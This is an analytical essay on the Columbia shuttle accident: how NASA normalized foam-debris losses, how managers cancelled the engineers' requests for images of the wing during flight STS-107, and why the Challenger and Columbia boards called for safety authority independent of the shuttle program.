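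STS-45, in March 1992, returned with two gouges in a carbon panel on the front of the right wing, the larger nearly two inches long. NASA closed the anomaly as unexplained but probably caused by orbital debris, although its safety office was still worried two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests later found bits of man-made metal in the panel but could not identify their source. The gouges showed that debris could damage a wing panel, but they were not evidence that foam could break one, and NASA never tested what a piece of bipod foam would do.

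In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 flights. They attributed about 40 percent of this risk to debris and found that 15 percent of the tiled area accounted for about 85 percent of the total risk. NASA could have used these figures to decide where to strengthen the orbiter first. The agency praised the work, but the Board thought NASA had not made full use of it. The analysis covered only tiles, so it would not have shown how much impact a carbon wing panel could take.

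NASA put more effort into reducing foam loss after STS-87 in November 1997, when Columbia came back with 109 large pits. It classified the damage as "out-of-family" and traced the unusually early shedding to a new gas used to make the foam, a replacement for one that harmed the ozone layer. The tank project thinned and vented the foam on the affected panels over nine flights. Managers closed the anomaly when shedding fell to an "acceptable level," which the Board found was the usual level before STS-87.

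### STS-112 and the next readiness review

Atlantis lost a corner of its left bipod ramp 33 seconds into STS-112 on October 7, 2002. The foam hit a ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank and left a dent three inches deep in the insulation there. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an in-flight anomaly. The program's requirements board, chaired by program manager Ron Dittemore, decided not to and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix.

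The action was due on December 5, although NASA planned to launch STS-113 on November 10. The deadline then slipped until after STS-107. If the ramp lost foam on one flight in ten, the chance of losing it on at least one of those two flights was nearly one in five.

At the STS-113 Flight Readiness Review on October 31, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying. According to his slides, foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue and experienced workers had made the ramps. He also claimed, incorrectly, that the ramp design had not changed for many flights. To reassure the review, he described the chance of losing foam as "no higher/no lower than previous flights," but those flights included STS-112, which had lost foam.

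NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the foam would stay on. It used only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew of, which left out the losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50, and it counted both ramps on each flight, although the right ramp had never lost foam. One loss among 122 ramps gives about 99 percent. However, NASA already knew of four losses from the left ramp, and the Board later counted 71 flights with usable images. Those figures give a loss rate of nearly 6 percent, even without the two losses NASA had missed.

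NASA's head of safety questioned both the tank project's case and the earlier hazard report that had called debris an accepted risk. After discussion, the participants dropped the claim that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue and agreed to call it an accepted risk. They had acknowledged a threat to the orbiter but approved the flight without changing the tank or updating the hazard report. No NASA procedure required anyone to revise a hazard analysis after an anomaly.

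According to Fox News, shuttle manager James Halsell later told Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, that declaring an anomaly after STS-112 would have made "no difference." He said engineers were already studying the problem and everyone at the review had been comfortable with the risk. He may have been right about STS-113, since NASA had closed earlier anomalies for weak reasons and had launched STS-45 with a foam anomaly still open. His answer is less convincing for STS-107, because program rules did not require its readiness review to discuss an unfinished action, and the review papers do not mention the foam from STS-112.

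Some managers changed their minds about the October review. Linda Ham had attended it without objecting. During STS-107, when she chaired the Mission Management Team, she reread the slides and wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is." Hale said in 2006 that NASA had not paid enough attention to foam before Columbia, according to Spaceflight Now.

### The February 2004 deadline

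In early 2001 the International Space Station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House limited it to a smaller design. NASA had to show it could control costs and keep to a schedule before the government would consider anything larger. The last American part of the smaller station was a connecting module called Node 2. The shuttle program calculated that with four flights a year, it could launch Node 2 by February 19, 2004. Sean O'Keefe, the White House budget official who had presented the station plan to Congress, soon became head of NASA.

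The date was realistic when NASA set it, but in the summer of 2002 technical problems grounded every shuttle. NASA then needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. It planned to have crews work through the holidays and to add a third daily shift at Kennedy.

Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure to meet the February 19 target for the Node 2 launch. Many workers disagreed, and several contacted the Board without being asked. One said he could not see why NASA was marching toward an "arbitrary date" at all costs. The Board sided with the workers, and records from before the accident support their account. More than half of the slides at O'Keefe's monthly program briefings typically dealt with the days to spare before the launch. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. In December 2002 the programs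 estimated that the launch would probably happen between March 19 and April 19, but they kept the February target.

The deadline's influence on the decision about foam is harder to show. Managers had another reason not to delay STS-113, which had to bring home a station crew that would pass its 180-day limit if the flight slipped beyond early December. The Board inferred the deadline's influence from these circumstances and said only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions such as the one on STS-112.

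### How the foam record compares with the O-rings

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to foam loss. As with the O-rings, engineers decided that the shuttle could tolerate the first damage, and that decision became the standard for later damage. The Board compared NASA's record of past damage to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each new case. Flights without obvious trouble came between the bad ones, and NASA judged each incident separately. NASA treated the foam strike on STS-112 as unlikely to happen again, just as it had treated the cold before flight 51-C.

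The Board had consulted Vaughan, so its conclusion is not independent support for her theory. It also overstated the similarity between the O-ring and foam histories by writing that NASA had lowered the booster joint's rating back to Criticality 1R before Challenger. According to the Rogers Commission, the joint was still rated Criticality 1.

However, foam damage looked like ordinary maintenance much sooner than burned O-rings did, because NASA had expected and budgeted for tile repairs after every flight from the start. The evidence of danger was also less direct, since foam mostly damaged tiles, while O-ring damage appeared on the part that later failed. Managers wrongly assumed that foam posed no danger to the wing.

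The most important difference is that the Board found no record of growing alarm about foam, while booster engineers had left one about the O-rings. Vaughan's explanation therefore fits the foam better than it fits the last months before Challenger, when some engineers no longer accepted O-ring damage as normal. At press briefings after Columbia broke up, Dittemore still doubted that foam was the cause, which suggests that his confidence was genuine.

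After STS-112, managers overruled the photo analysts, who had recommended a more serious classification for the foam loss but had not opposed a launch. In its account of the two readiness reviews that followed, the Board names nobody who asked NASA to ground a shuttle because of foam.

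## The requests for images during Columbia's last flight

Columbia had been in orbit for just under a day when NASA learned that something had hit its left wing. At 9:30 a.m. on January 17, 2003, engineers at Marshall saw the strike on launch video, and colleagues at Kennedy found it on sharper film within the hour. Both teams belonged to the Intercenter Photo Working Group. Three months earlier, managers had overruled the group's advice about the foam loss on STS-112.

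The film did not show what the debris had done to the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, three camera sites could have filmed the strike. One lost track of the shuttle, one had a badly maintained, out-of-focus lens, and the third showed only the top of the wing. No fragments passed over the top, so the analysts concluded that the debris had hit below the leading edge. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb, and they wanted a picture of the wing in orbit.

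The crew may have had useful footage too. The astronaut David Brown had filmed the fuel tank as it fell away and sent down 35 seconds of video, but by then the bipod area had rotated out of view. The Board concluded from NASA's crew training that he had probably filmed more, but nobody on the ground asked him for it.

### The first weekend

On the afternoon of January 17, Bob Page, who chaired the photo group, asked Wayne Hale for images of the wing. Hale, then a shuttle manager at Kennedy, had a Top Secret clearance and knew from his years as a flight director how NASA requested pictures from the military. He agreed to look into it.

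Other managers had already decided, before anyone had analyzed the strike, that it was probably harmless. By 4:28 p.m. Ralph Roe, who headed the shuttle's vehicle engineering office, and Bill Reeves of United Space Alliance had agreed that work on it could wait until after the weekend, partly because they thought the carbon panels on the wing's edge were tough. A United Space Alliance manager had written in an e-mail that the panels were "extremely resilient" and that the shuttle could make one safe re-entry even if something had penetrated them.

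United Space Alliance initially classified the strike as out-of-family, meaning outside NASA's experience. NASA's procedures required the engineers studying such a strike to become a "Tiger Team" with written duties and a program manager in charge. They instead became the Debris Assessment Team, led jointly by Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the thermal protection system, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said the team was in "organizational limbo." Program managers told it to report by January 24 and gave it no other guidance.

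Boeing's engineers worked through the holiday weekend anyway. They estimated that the debris was about 20 inches long and had hit the wing at roughly 750 feet per second, at an angle of less than 20 degrees. These estimates later proved very accurate. On Sunday Rocha e-mailed a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate to ask whether anyone was arranging for the crew to inspect the wing, but he never got an answer.

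### What the Crater model computed

To estimate the damage, the Boeing engineers used Crater, a formula for how deeply a piece of debris would dig into a heat-resistant tile. Engineers had devised it in 1966 for micrometeoroids and later adapted it to the shuttle:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage. L, d and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from fitting the formula to experiments. For debris of the same shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to diameter, so a mistake in how the formula treats size directly affects the prediction.

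Size was also where the foam fell furthest outside the tested range, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board showed by comparing the two:

| Quantity | Range behind Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
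| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam was about 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. During the flight, the team put the figure at 640 times because it used a larger estimate of the foam's size. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because nobody believed that a bigger piece could hit an orbiter. NASA normally used Crater on launch day to assess small pieces of ice and had never before used it during a flight.

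The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam. Boeing had just moved the work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the wing's aluminum skin. The team argued that the real damage would be less severe because Crater ignored the denser, stronger bottom layer of each tile, and because in tests it had predicted deeper holes than the debris actually made. The second reason was mistaken, because Crater had overestimated damage only from small pieces. Nobody knew whether it would overestimate or underestimate the damage from a piece this large.

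For the carbon panels, the team used a similar formula, calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice less than an inch thick. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. Twelve of the team's possible debris paths ended on tiles and one ended on the carbon edge, at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam would not penetrate at that angle because it was lighter than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels and concentrated on the tiles.

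The engineers, not their managers, discounted both warnings. But they also knew that the risk depended on where the foam had hit. The seals around the landing gear door, for example, were more vulnerable than the surrounding tiles. So the team agreed on Monday, January 20, to try to get images.

### Three requests through three channels

None of the three requests for military images began the way it was supposed to. A request was supposed to go through the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support during a flight, and then the Mission Management Team, before the flight dynamics officer in Mission Control sent it to the military.

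| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, for the photo analysts | Wayne Hale at Kennedy | Hale asked a military representative on January 22 to begin planning, and NASA canceled the work that morning |
| January 21 | Bob White of United Space Alliance, for his employees on the debris team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson | Austin asked a military support office what it would take, and Linda Ham ended the effort the next day |
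| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, for the whole debris team | Paul Shack, head of Johnson's shuttle engineering office | Shack passed on word the next day that the orbiter's managers were not asking for outside help |

Rocha wrote to Shack after the team's first formal meeting, where every member had supported the request for images. He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" and warned that without better pictures the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible." He wrote to his own department because managers from the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team had taken little part in the team's work. As a result, program managers saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

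Austin told the military that he was only gathering information, but the next morning an Air Force officer wrote that the office was "working his request." Hale's call on January 22 reached U.S. Strategic Command, which started looking for telescopes and other equipment that could photograph Columbia. Hale also asked Phil Engelauf, who represented Mission Control on the Mission Management Team, to have the flight dynamics officer make the request official. Engelauf had begun to do so when Ham, the team's chair, intervened.

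### Ham's search for a requirement

Program rules called for the Mission Management Team to meet every day, but it met only five times during the flight and not at all over the holiday weekend. On January 21, it discussed the foam after going through Columbia's landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Don McCormack, who ran the Mission Evaluation Room, said engineers were considering what to do if the wing was damaged. Ham replied that possible damage hardly mattered while Columbia was in orbit, since there was "not much we can do about it." She was more interested in NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after earlier foam losses.

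The Board thought Ham's attention had shifted to the next mission, which she was due to help manage and which NASA would have to delay if those reasons were bad. Ham gave a different explanation at a press conference in July 2003 (SpaceRef, *Transcript of NASA Press Conference*, 2003). She said she had been thinking aloud, knew that the shuttle carried no repair kit, and hoped the earlier review had shown that foam was too light to harm an orbiter. Her e-mails support the last point. On January 22 she asked Austin and Roe whether foam's low density ruled out dangerous damage. Austin's answer began with "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas, but it came that afternoon, after Ham had ended the requests for images.

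That morning Austin had called Ham about his own inquiry and Hale's. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, she then asked four people whether there was a "requirement" for images. They were Roe, Engelauf, the duty manager in the Mission Evaluation Room, and Loren Shriver, deputy program manager at United Space Alliance. All four said they had not asked for images, knew of no official request and could not identify a requirement. At 8:30 a.m. a NASA liaison officer called Strategic Command and canceled the request, less than 90 minutes after NASA had made it. He said NASA had found its own resources.

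Ham told reporters in July that she had wanted to find out who was asking for images and what they needed to see, so that NASA could make a proper request. She said she could not find anyone, "so we did not pursue that." She said she was not reluctant to ask for outside help, and that the Mission Management Team had never turned down a request, since nobody had brought it one. She added that the people who wanted images had attended the team's meetings but had not spoken up.

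The two accounts agree about whom Ham called and what they told her. But she never asked the Debris Assessment Team, even though it was analyzing the strike. Later in the press conference, in a part SpaceRef also transcribed, she recalled Austin telling her that people on United Space Alliance's orbiter staff wanted the picture. That was a clue to where the request came from, since one of the team's two leaders worked for that company.

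Ham also recalled telling Hale that she had been "spending the day" trying to find the source of the request. By the Board's timeline, she could have searched only briefly before the cancellation. A log entry at 10:37 a.m. recorded that she, Roe and Shriver saw no need for the Air Force to look at Columbia.

The Board also found evidence that she had other reasons. Another person's personal notes recorded her saying that images would be pointless because NASA could do nothing about any damage, and that the program did not want to spend the resources. She also worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt its science experiments. She and other managers doubted that the images would be sharp enough, although nobody in the flight's chain of command had the clearance to know what the military's best equipment could show. These reasons for refusing a request fit poorly with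 an account in which she simply failed to find one. The notes are secondhand, but they match what she said at the meeting the day before.

### Proof before pictures

A United Space Alliance manager told Madera that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need." She put the question on the agenda for the Debris Assessment Team's meeting that afternoon. When investigators later asked the members what the phrase meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious but knew of no rule that made images mandatory.

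The team needed images to find out whether the wing was dangerously damaged, but managers wanted evidence of dangerous damage before they would ask for images. Engineers had faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch. The Columbia engineers also mistook the refusal for a final answer to their own request, when Ham had been responding partly to Hale's call on behalf of the photo analysts.

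After the meeting, Rocha read Shack's reply and wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible." He said severe damage in the worst place could present "potentially grave hazards," and recalled NASA's safety posters telling employees to say so if something was not safe. "Yes, it's that serious," he wrote. He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and that, having raised the matter with Shack, he would defer to management's judgment.

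Rocha had another chance the next day, January 23, when Barbara Conte of Mission Control's parent directorate offered to pursue the images through her organization. He declined because program managers would still have to agree, and he did not think the team could persuade them without definitive data. Conte and a colleague raised the matter anyway with LeRoy Cain, the flight director for re-entry. Cain checked with Engelauf and wrote that he considered it "a dead issue." On the same day, a NASA liaison officer asked Strategic Command to make sure future requests came through official channels.

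Much of the managers' confidence came from Calvin Schomburg, an engineer at Johnson whom they considered an expert on thermal protection. He knew tiles well but was not an expert on the carbon panels. When he asked Boeing's analysts why they wanted images, they said something the size of a large cooler had hit the shuttle at 500 miles an hour. When he pressed them for more reasons, they said the images would at least let NASA know what had happened if something went terribly wrong. That afternoon the team considered including a slide about images in its presentation to managers, but eventually dropped the idea.

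### From the briefing room to the managers

So many engineers came to the Debris Assessment Team's briefing at 7 a.m. on January 24 that some had to stand in the hallway. Engineers from Boeing and United Space Alliance presented five damage scenarios to McCormack, with a sixth still unfinished. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that Crater had never been tested on anything close to the foam's size. They still concluded that their analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue.

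An hour later McCormack summarized this for the Mission Management Team without showing the charts. He mentioned Crater but not that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle, and that one case was still unfinished. He added that tile damage could be significant but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Nobody asked a technical question, but Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and McCormack said it would. He also said he saw no issue if the foam had hit the carbon panels, although the team had hardly studied them.

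Boeing's slides had already understated some of the doubts. Edward Tufte, who had criticized the engineers' charts after Challenger, told the New York Times that the headlines on the slides were much more optimistic than the details below them. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) quotes him calling the result "a double filtering," because managers heard only a summary of a summary. He still blamed senior managers for not looking further, since one slide showed that the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the test data.

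Rocha told ABC News after the accident that he regretted not speaking up at the Mission Management Team meeting. His reasons for not sending his e-mail probably applied there too, since speaking up would have meant going over Shack's head in front of the program's managers. Other members of the debris team told the Board that they expected peers and managers to ridicule them if they raised contrary views about safety. An engineer who attended some of the meetings told Wald and Schwartz that "no one ever wanted to be first." In Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), Ham, Cain and Engelauf all said that NASA encouraged people to speak. They may have believed this, but none of them seems to have asked the engineers directly whether they still wanted pictures.

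By the time the sixth case was finished, Rocha was less worried. He spoke to two Boeing analysts on January 26, accepted their results and reported that there was no safety-of-flight issue, even if the foam had hit near the landing gear door. He also wrote that the briefing had left Ham with the false impression that the work was complete, and McCormack corrected this at the next day's meeting. On January 27 a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers at Johnson whether they agreed with the conclusion, and they did. Most of the structural engineers there still wanted images but had given up trying to show a mandatory need for them.

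### The last days in orbit

The crew knew about the strike but not about the argument over it. On January 23 a flight director had e-mailed the commander and pilot so that a reporter's question would not surprise them, and he wrote that there was "absolutely no concern for entry."

Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, heard about the foam from a colleague at Johnson on January 27. They worried that heat might burst the tires, so Daugherty simulated landings with two flat tires. They first planned to run the simulations after hours because astronauts were using the simulator and the Mission Management Team had made no formal request. The results suggested that the crew could survive such a landing but that it would be very dangerous. Daugherty sent his favorable results to a wide group at Johnson and the worst ones only to his own managers and a few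 engineers. Neither he nor his managers told the Mission Management Team.

NASA had one more opportunity to get images on January 29, when William Readdy, the head of space flight at headquarters, discussed a military offer to take them. He accepted the offer, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had already concluded that the foam was not a safety issue. The military had not taken the images when Columbia broke up three days later.

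### Firing foam at a wing

After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had engineers in San Antonio, Texas, use a large gas gun to fire blocks of foam at parts of a shuttle wing. Early tests used fiberglass panels. Warwick reported in *Further firings planned to reinforce wing panel findings* that the test on June 6, 2003, was the first to use real carbon panels. The foam weighed 1.67 pounds and struck at 768 feet per second and an angle of 20.6 degrees, according to a briefing transcribed by SpaceRef.

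In the test, the foam cracked the panel after striking it at just inside the 21-degree angle at which the Debris Assessment Team had judged that foam would not penetrate. The result did not settle the matter, since some investigators had expected a large hole and the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported doubts that the crack was big enough to let in hot gas.

In July the engineers fired a block of about the same weight at panel 8, the most likely site of the damage on Columbia, and aimed it to concentrate the impact on a smaller area. It struck at 777 feet per second and 25.1 degrees and made a hole about 16 inches across. The engineers said the panel received the same total energy as in earlier tests or slightly less, so the exact place and angle of the strike, details the debris team had lacked, could matter a great deal.

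The test disproved the belief, shared by managers and many engineers, that foam was too light to break a carbon panel, but it could not show that Columbia's hole was the same size as the one in the test. Radar had tracked an unidentified object drifting away from Columbia on its second day in orbit. Scott Hubbard, the Board member in charge of the tests, thought it was a broken piece of panel like the one the July test produced, according to Warwick.

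### Could NASA have saved the crew?

Several NASA officials told the Board that nothing could have saved the astronauts even if NASA had known about the damage. The Board asked NASA to check this. NASA's *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) assumed that managers requested images on January 18, found them inconclusive, and sent two astronauts out to look at the wing on January 20. One would have braced himself between the cargo bay door and the wing while the other climbed down his body to see the underside. NASA thought this inspection was likely to succeed and carried little risk of injury.

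The crew would then have had to wait for help. Columbia carried 69 canisters of lithium hydroxide, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. If the astronauts had rested for much of the day, the canisters would have lasted until the morning of February 15. Oxygen, food and water would have lasted longer.

Atlantis was due to fly on March 1, and its engines were already installed. Crews at Kennedy could have had it ready by about February 10 if they had worked around the clock from January 20. Four astronauts would have flown it to within about 20 feet of Columbia and held it there for eight or nine hours while two of them helped Columbia's seven crew members across in spacesuits. Mission Control would then have steered the empty Columbia into the South Pacific.

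In a summary reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the Board called this "challenging but feasible" and said Kennedy would not have had to skip any necessary tests. But NASA listed several steps it would have dropped, including a practice countdown, a test for leaks in the engines' fuel system and the Flight Readiness Review. It thought eliminating the tests carried little or no risk, but warned that rushing everything at once was riskier than its ratings for the separate steps.

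Repairing the wing was much less promising. The crew would have stuffed metal from the cabin and bags of water into an assumed six-inch hole, let the water freeze, and hoped that the wing held until they could parachute out at about 34,000 feet. NASA thought this was unlikely to work, and the chances were worse if the real hole was closer in size to the one in the July test. Columbia could not have reached the International Space Station, which was in a different orbit. The debris team had also found no re-entry path that would greatly reduce the heating around the damage.

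The rescue depended on two generous assumptions. NASA had to be sure of the damage within days, and it had to launch Atlantis with the same kind of foam that had just damaged Columbia. Spaceflight Now reported that these assumptions made a rescue almost impossible in practice, since managers had no proof of a hole so early in the flight. The lack of proof was a weak reason not to look for a hole, especially as the study did not assume that the first images would be conclusive. The risk to Atlantis is a stronger objection. At least two of the previous three flights had lost bipod foam, and nobody could have fixed the problem in three weeks. Ham said in July that NASA would certainly have attempted a rescue. CBS News' *Shuttle Rescue Try Was Possible* quoted Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, on its chances: "I've got no idea if it would have been successful or not."

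The timing also affects how much blame Ham's cancellation deserves. The Board thought NASA needed to know about the damage before January 22, the day she ended the requests. Rocha had written to Shack only the previous afternoon, so even immediate approval might have come too late for a rescue. Page had asked Hale on January 17, when there was still time, but Hale did not call the military for five days. The earlier delays may therefore have hurt the crew's chances of rescue as much as the cancellation did.

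On January 21, just after McCormack told her that engineers planned to study the options, Ham said that little could be done. She was right about a repair but too pessimistic about a rescue. Managers did not pursue the study, and NASA worked out a rescue plan only after the crew had died.

### How the dissent differed from Challenger's

Thiokol's engineers had persuaded their company to advise against launching Challenger, so managers could proceed only by reversing that recommendation. The Columbia engineers asked for information instead, so the Mission Management Team had no recommendation from them to reject. They made their requests to different people in separate offices, who mostly did not know about one another's efforts.

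The Columbia engineers were also less certain than Boisjoly and Thompson had been. The Debris Assessment Team officially concluded that the foam posed no danger to the flight, and Rocha endorsed that conclusion. Managers denied the engineers images that might have shown their analysis was wrong, but they did not overrule a warning that the shuttle would be lost.

Following Thiokol's advice would have delayed Challenger's launch, perhaps for days. Taking images of Columbia would have been less disruptive, requiring only some hours of experiment time and some military effort. But because the request seemed minor, it was easy to dismiss without a meeting. Ham ended it with a few telephone calls, and most of the people who wanted the images never heard her reasons.

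Thiokol's managers had to vote, and NASA asked them to put their new recommendation in writing, but nobody on the Mission Management Team had to sign a decision against taking pictures of Columbia. Ham signed the minutes of the January 24 meeting, but they do not mention the foam strike.

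## Why both boards called for safety authority outside the program

After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. No one had told the Commission whether the reliability engineers approved of the launch, and nobody had thought to invite one to the call between Thiokol and Marshall. The Commission devoted a chapter of its report to what it called the "silent safety program."

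### Safety staff before Challenger

The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety, reliability and quality assurance throughout NASA. On his staff of 20, one person spent a quarter of their time on this work for the shuttle and another spent a tenth. Johnson had many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in the hardware that Marshall managed, including the boosters. At Kennedy, most of the safety offices reported to the managers who prepared the shuttle for launch. At Marshall, Wiley Bunn, the head of reliability and quality assurance, worked for the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Bunn's office was also losing people while the number of flights rose.

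NASA had apparently let its safety offices shrink because it thought that a shuttle past its test flights needed less checking. The Commission thought the shuttle needed more checking, because frequent flights produced more anomalies and left less time to deal with each one. When Challenger lifted off, the readiness reviews had not considered a serious brake failure or the O-ring erosion from the flight before it.

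Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, described to the Commission five communication or organizational failures behind the launch decision. The Commission traced four of them to the safety program: poor rules for reporting problems, too little trend analysis, a misleading rating for the booster joint, and the absence of safety staff from important discussions. Marshall had changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1 in 1982, but most problem reports still listed it as 1R, as if it had a backup. Marshall's problem-tracking system still had the old rating five weeks after the accident. Bunn called this "a sheer quality escape," meaning an avoidable problem that the quality program had failed to prevent. He also said if his staff had put the O-ring record together properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

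The Commission may have been too optimistic in concluding that an effective safety organization could have acted to prevent the accident. Marshall and Thiokol compiled the history of O-ring damage in 1985 and still recommended flying. Johnson's safety director had proposed the 1983 change that stopped most problem reports from reaching Level II. Better analysis would have helped only if the people who did it had wanted to challenge the booster project and had the power to do so.

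NASA's two safety panels had not provided the missing safety oversight. Congress had created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but the Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joint. A separate crew safety panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group that did not take over its work.

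The Commission recommended a new safety office under an associate administrator who would report directly to the head of NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later quoted the recommendation, which called for the office to have "direct authority" over safety, reliability and quality assurance throughout the agency, enough staff to do the work, and independence from NASA's other functions and programs.

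### An office that did not control the money

James Fletcher, then NASA's administrator, created the headquarters office in July 1986, and the early reviews were good. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987) that NASA had addressed or was addressing the intent of all 39 recommendations in the Commission's report. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote that the office, under George Rodney, had come a long way toward being "an essentially independent certification authority." Its staff could now sign off on design reviews, test results and launch criteria. The panel added that the office's future success would depend largely on support from NASA's management.

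The new safety office did not control most of the money for safety work at the field centers. According to GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990), the centers' safety organizations had budgets of about $124 million that year. More than 90 percent came from the projects they oversaw and from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. At Marshall, the new safety office provided only $1.1 million of the $13.4 million, all of it reserved for specific tasks.

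Safety managers at Johnson, for example, said that the space station project had badly underfunded their work and then refused to provide more money. They ran what they called a "minimal" program with money from another headquarters office. Their director had written to headquarters in 1989 that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity," and that NASA had paid for safety in the same way before Challenger. Goddard, a center in Maryland, was the exception. Its safety managers had never had trouble getting money and thought that project managers, who were responsible for safety, should pay for it.

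GAO recommended that the headquarters safety office control the whole safety budget, although it had found no case in which the existing arrangement had made safety work less effective. The Columbia Board later overstated GAO's criticism. It quoted GAO as concluding that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization," but GAO was summarizing what the Rogers Commission had found in 1986. GAO itself concluded that the new structure seemed adequate but that its funding put its independence at risk. NASA still had not centralized the funding when Columbia was lost.

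### The warnings of 1999 and 2002

GAO's *Space Shuttle* (March 1996) reported that NASA had built an open culture in which people could discuss safety concerns and take them to higher managers. Later that year, NASA began handing the shuttle's daily operations to United Space Alliance under a single contract. NASA had inspected much of the work itself, an approach it called "oversight." It now relied more on reviews and statistics, which it called "insight," and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. In November, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

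NASA ordered a broader review in September 1999, after shuttle flight STS-93 had an electrical short and an engine leak. Inspectors then found similar wiring damage on every orbiter, and NASA grounded the fleet for repairs. Henry McDonald (not Allan McDonald of Thiokol) chaired the review. In *Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003* (McDonald, 2003), he said that NASA's administrator told him to "leave no stone unturned" and that his team produced more than 90 findings.

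NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) describes another case of managers accepting damage because it had caused no serious harm. Technicians had repaired damaged oxygen injectors in the shuttle's main engines by plugging them with pins. Pins had come loose 19 times without rupturing an engine nozzle, so the program accepted the risk. On STS-93, a loose pin ruptured a nozzle. The team warned NASA not to accept a risk "solely because of prior success."

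McDonald's team also thought that cost-cutting had eroded the program's risk management. It wanted NASA's safety organization to become an independent overseer again, rather than "simply a 'safety auditor.'" This does not necessarily contradict the favorable 1996 review, because those auditors asked whether people could raise concerns, while McDonald's team asked whether enough qualified people still checked the work. The large operations contract had also begun between the two reviews.

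The most specific proposal before the Columbia accident came from a study of whether private companies could take over more of the shuttle program. In July 2002 the study's 14-member task force, supported by the RAND Corporation, told NASA that the agency had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. The task force suggested that each launch should require "three keys," held by NASA, the operating contractor, and an independent safety organization, so that any of them could stop a launch.

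The Columbia Accident Investigation Board liked the principle but did not consider the third key a perfect solution. The headquarters safety office already had to sign the certificate of flight readiness, and this had not stopped the launch of STS-113. NASA's head of safety questioned the foam argument at that flight's readiness review, but the only result was a new label for the risk. A launch key would also have been useless after the foam hit Columbia, and the Board wanted an independent organization that could also step in during a flight.

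### The Columbia Board's case that nothing had changed

The Columbia board wrote that it had expected to find a vigorous safety organization at NASA, very different from the one the Rogers Commission had described. NASA officials said in their first briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board concluded that the shuttle program did not work this way.

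One division chief at Johnson represented his center, the shuttle program and headquarters on safety. He advised the program manager and, before each launch, ran a safety review for headquarters that covered his own work. Programs still "bought" safety services from the centers, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the managers they were supposed to check. The experts could also do little analysis of their own. The Board said this left them to rubber-stamp the program's decisions or try to win an argument in committee against people who almost always had more information.

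Safety staff were absent from the Thiokol call in 1986. In 2003 they attended the meetings of the Debris Assessment Team, the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they "simply listened and concurred." They had little to contribute without independent analysis or the authority to stop anything, which is strong evidence that the reforms after Challenger had not gone far enough.

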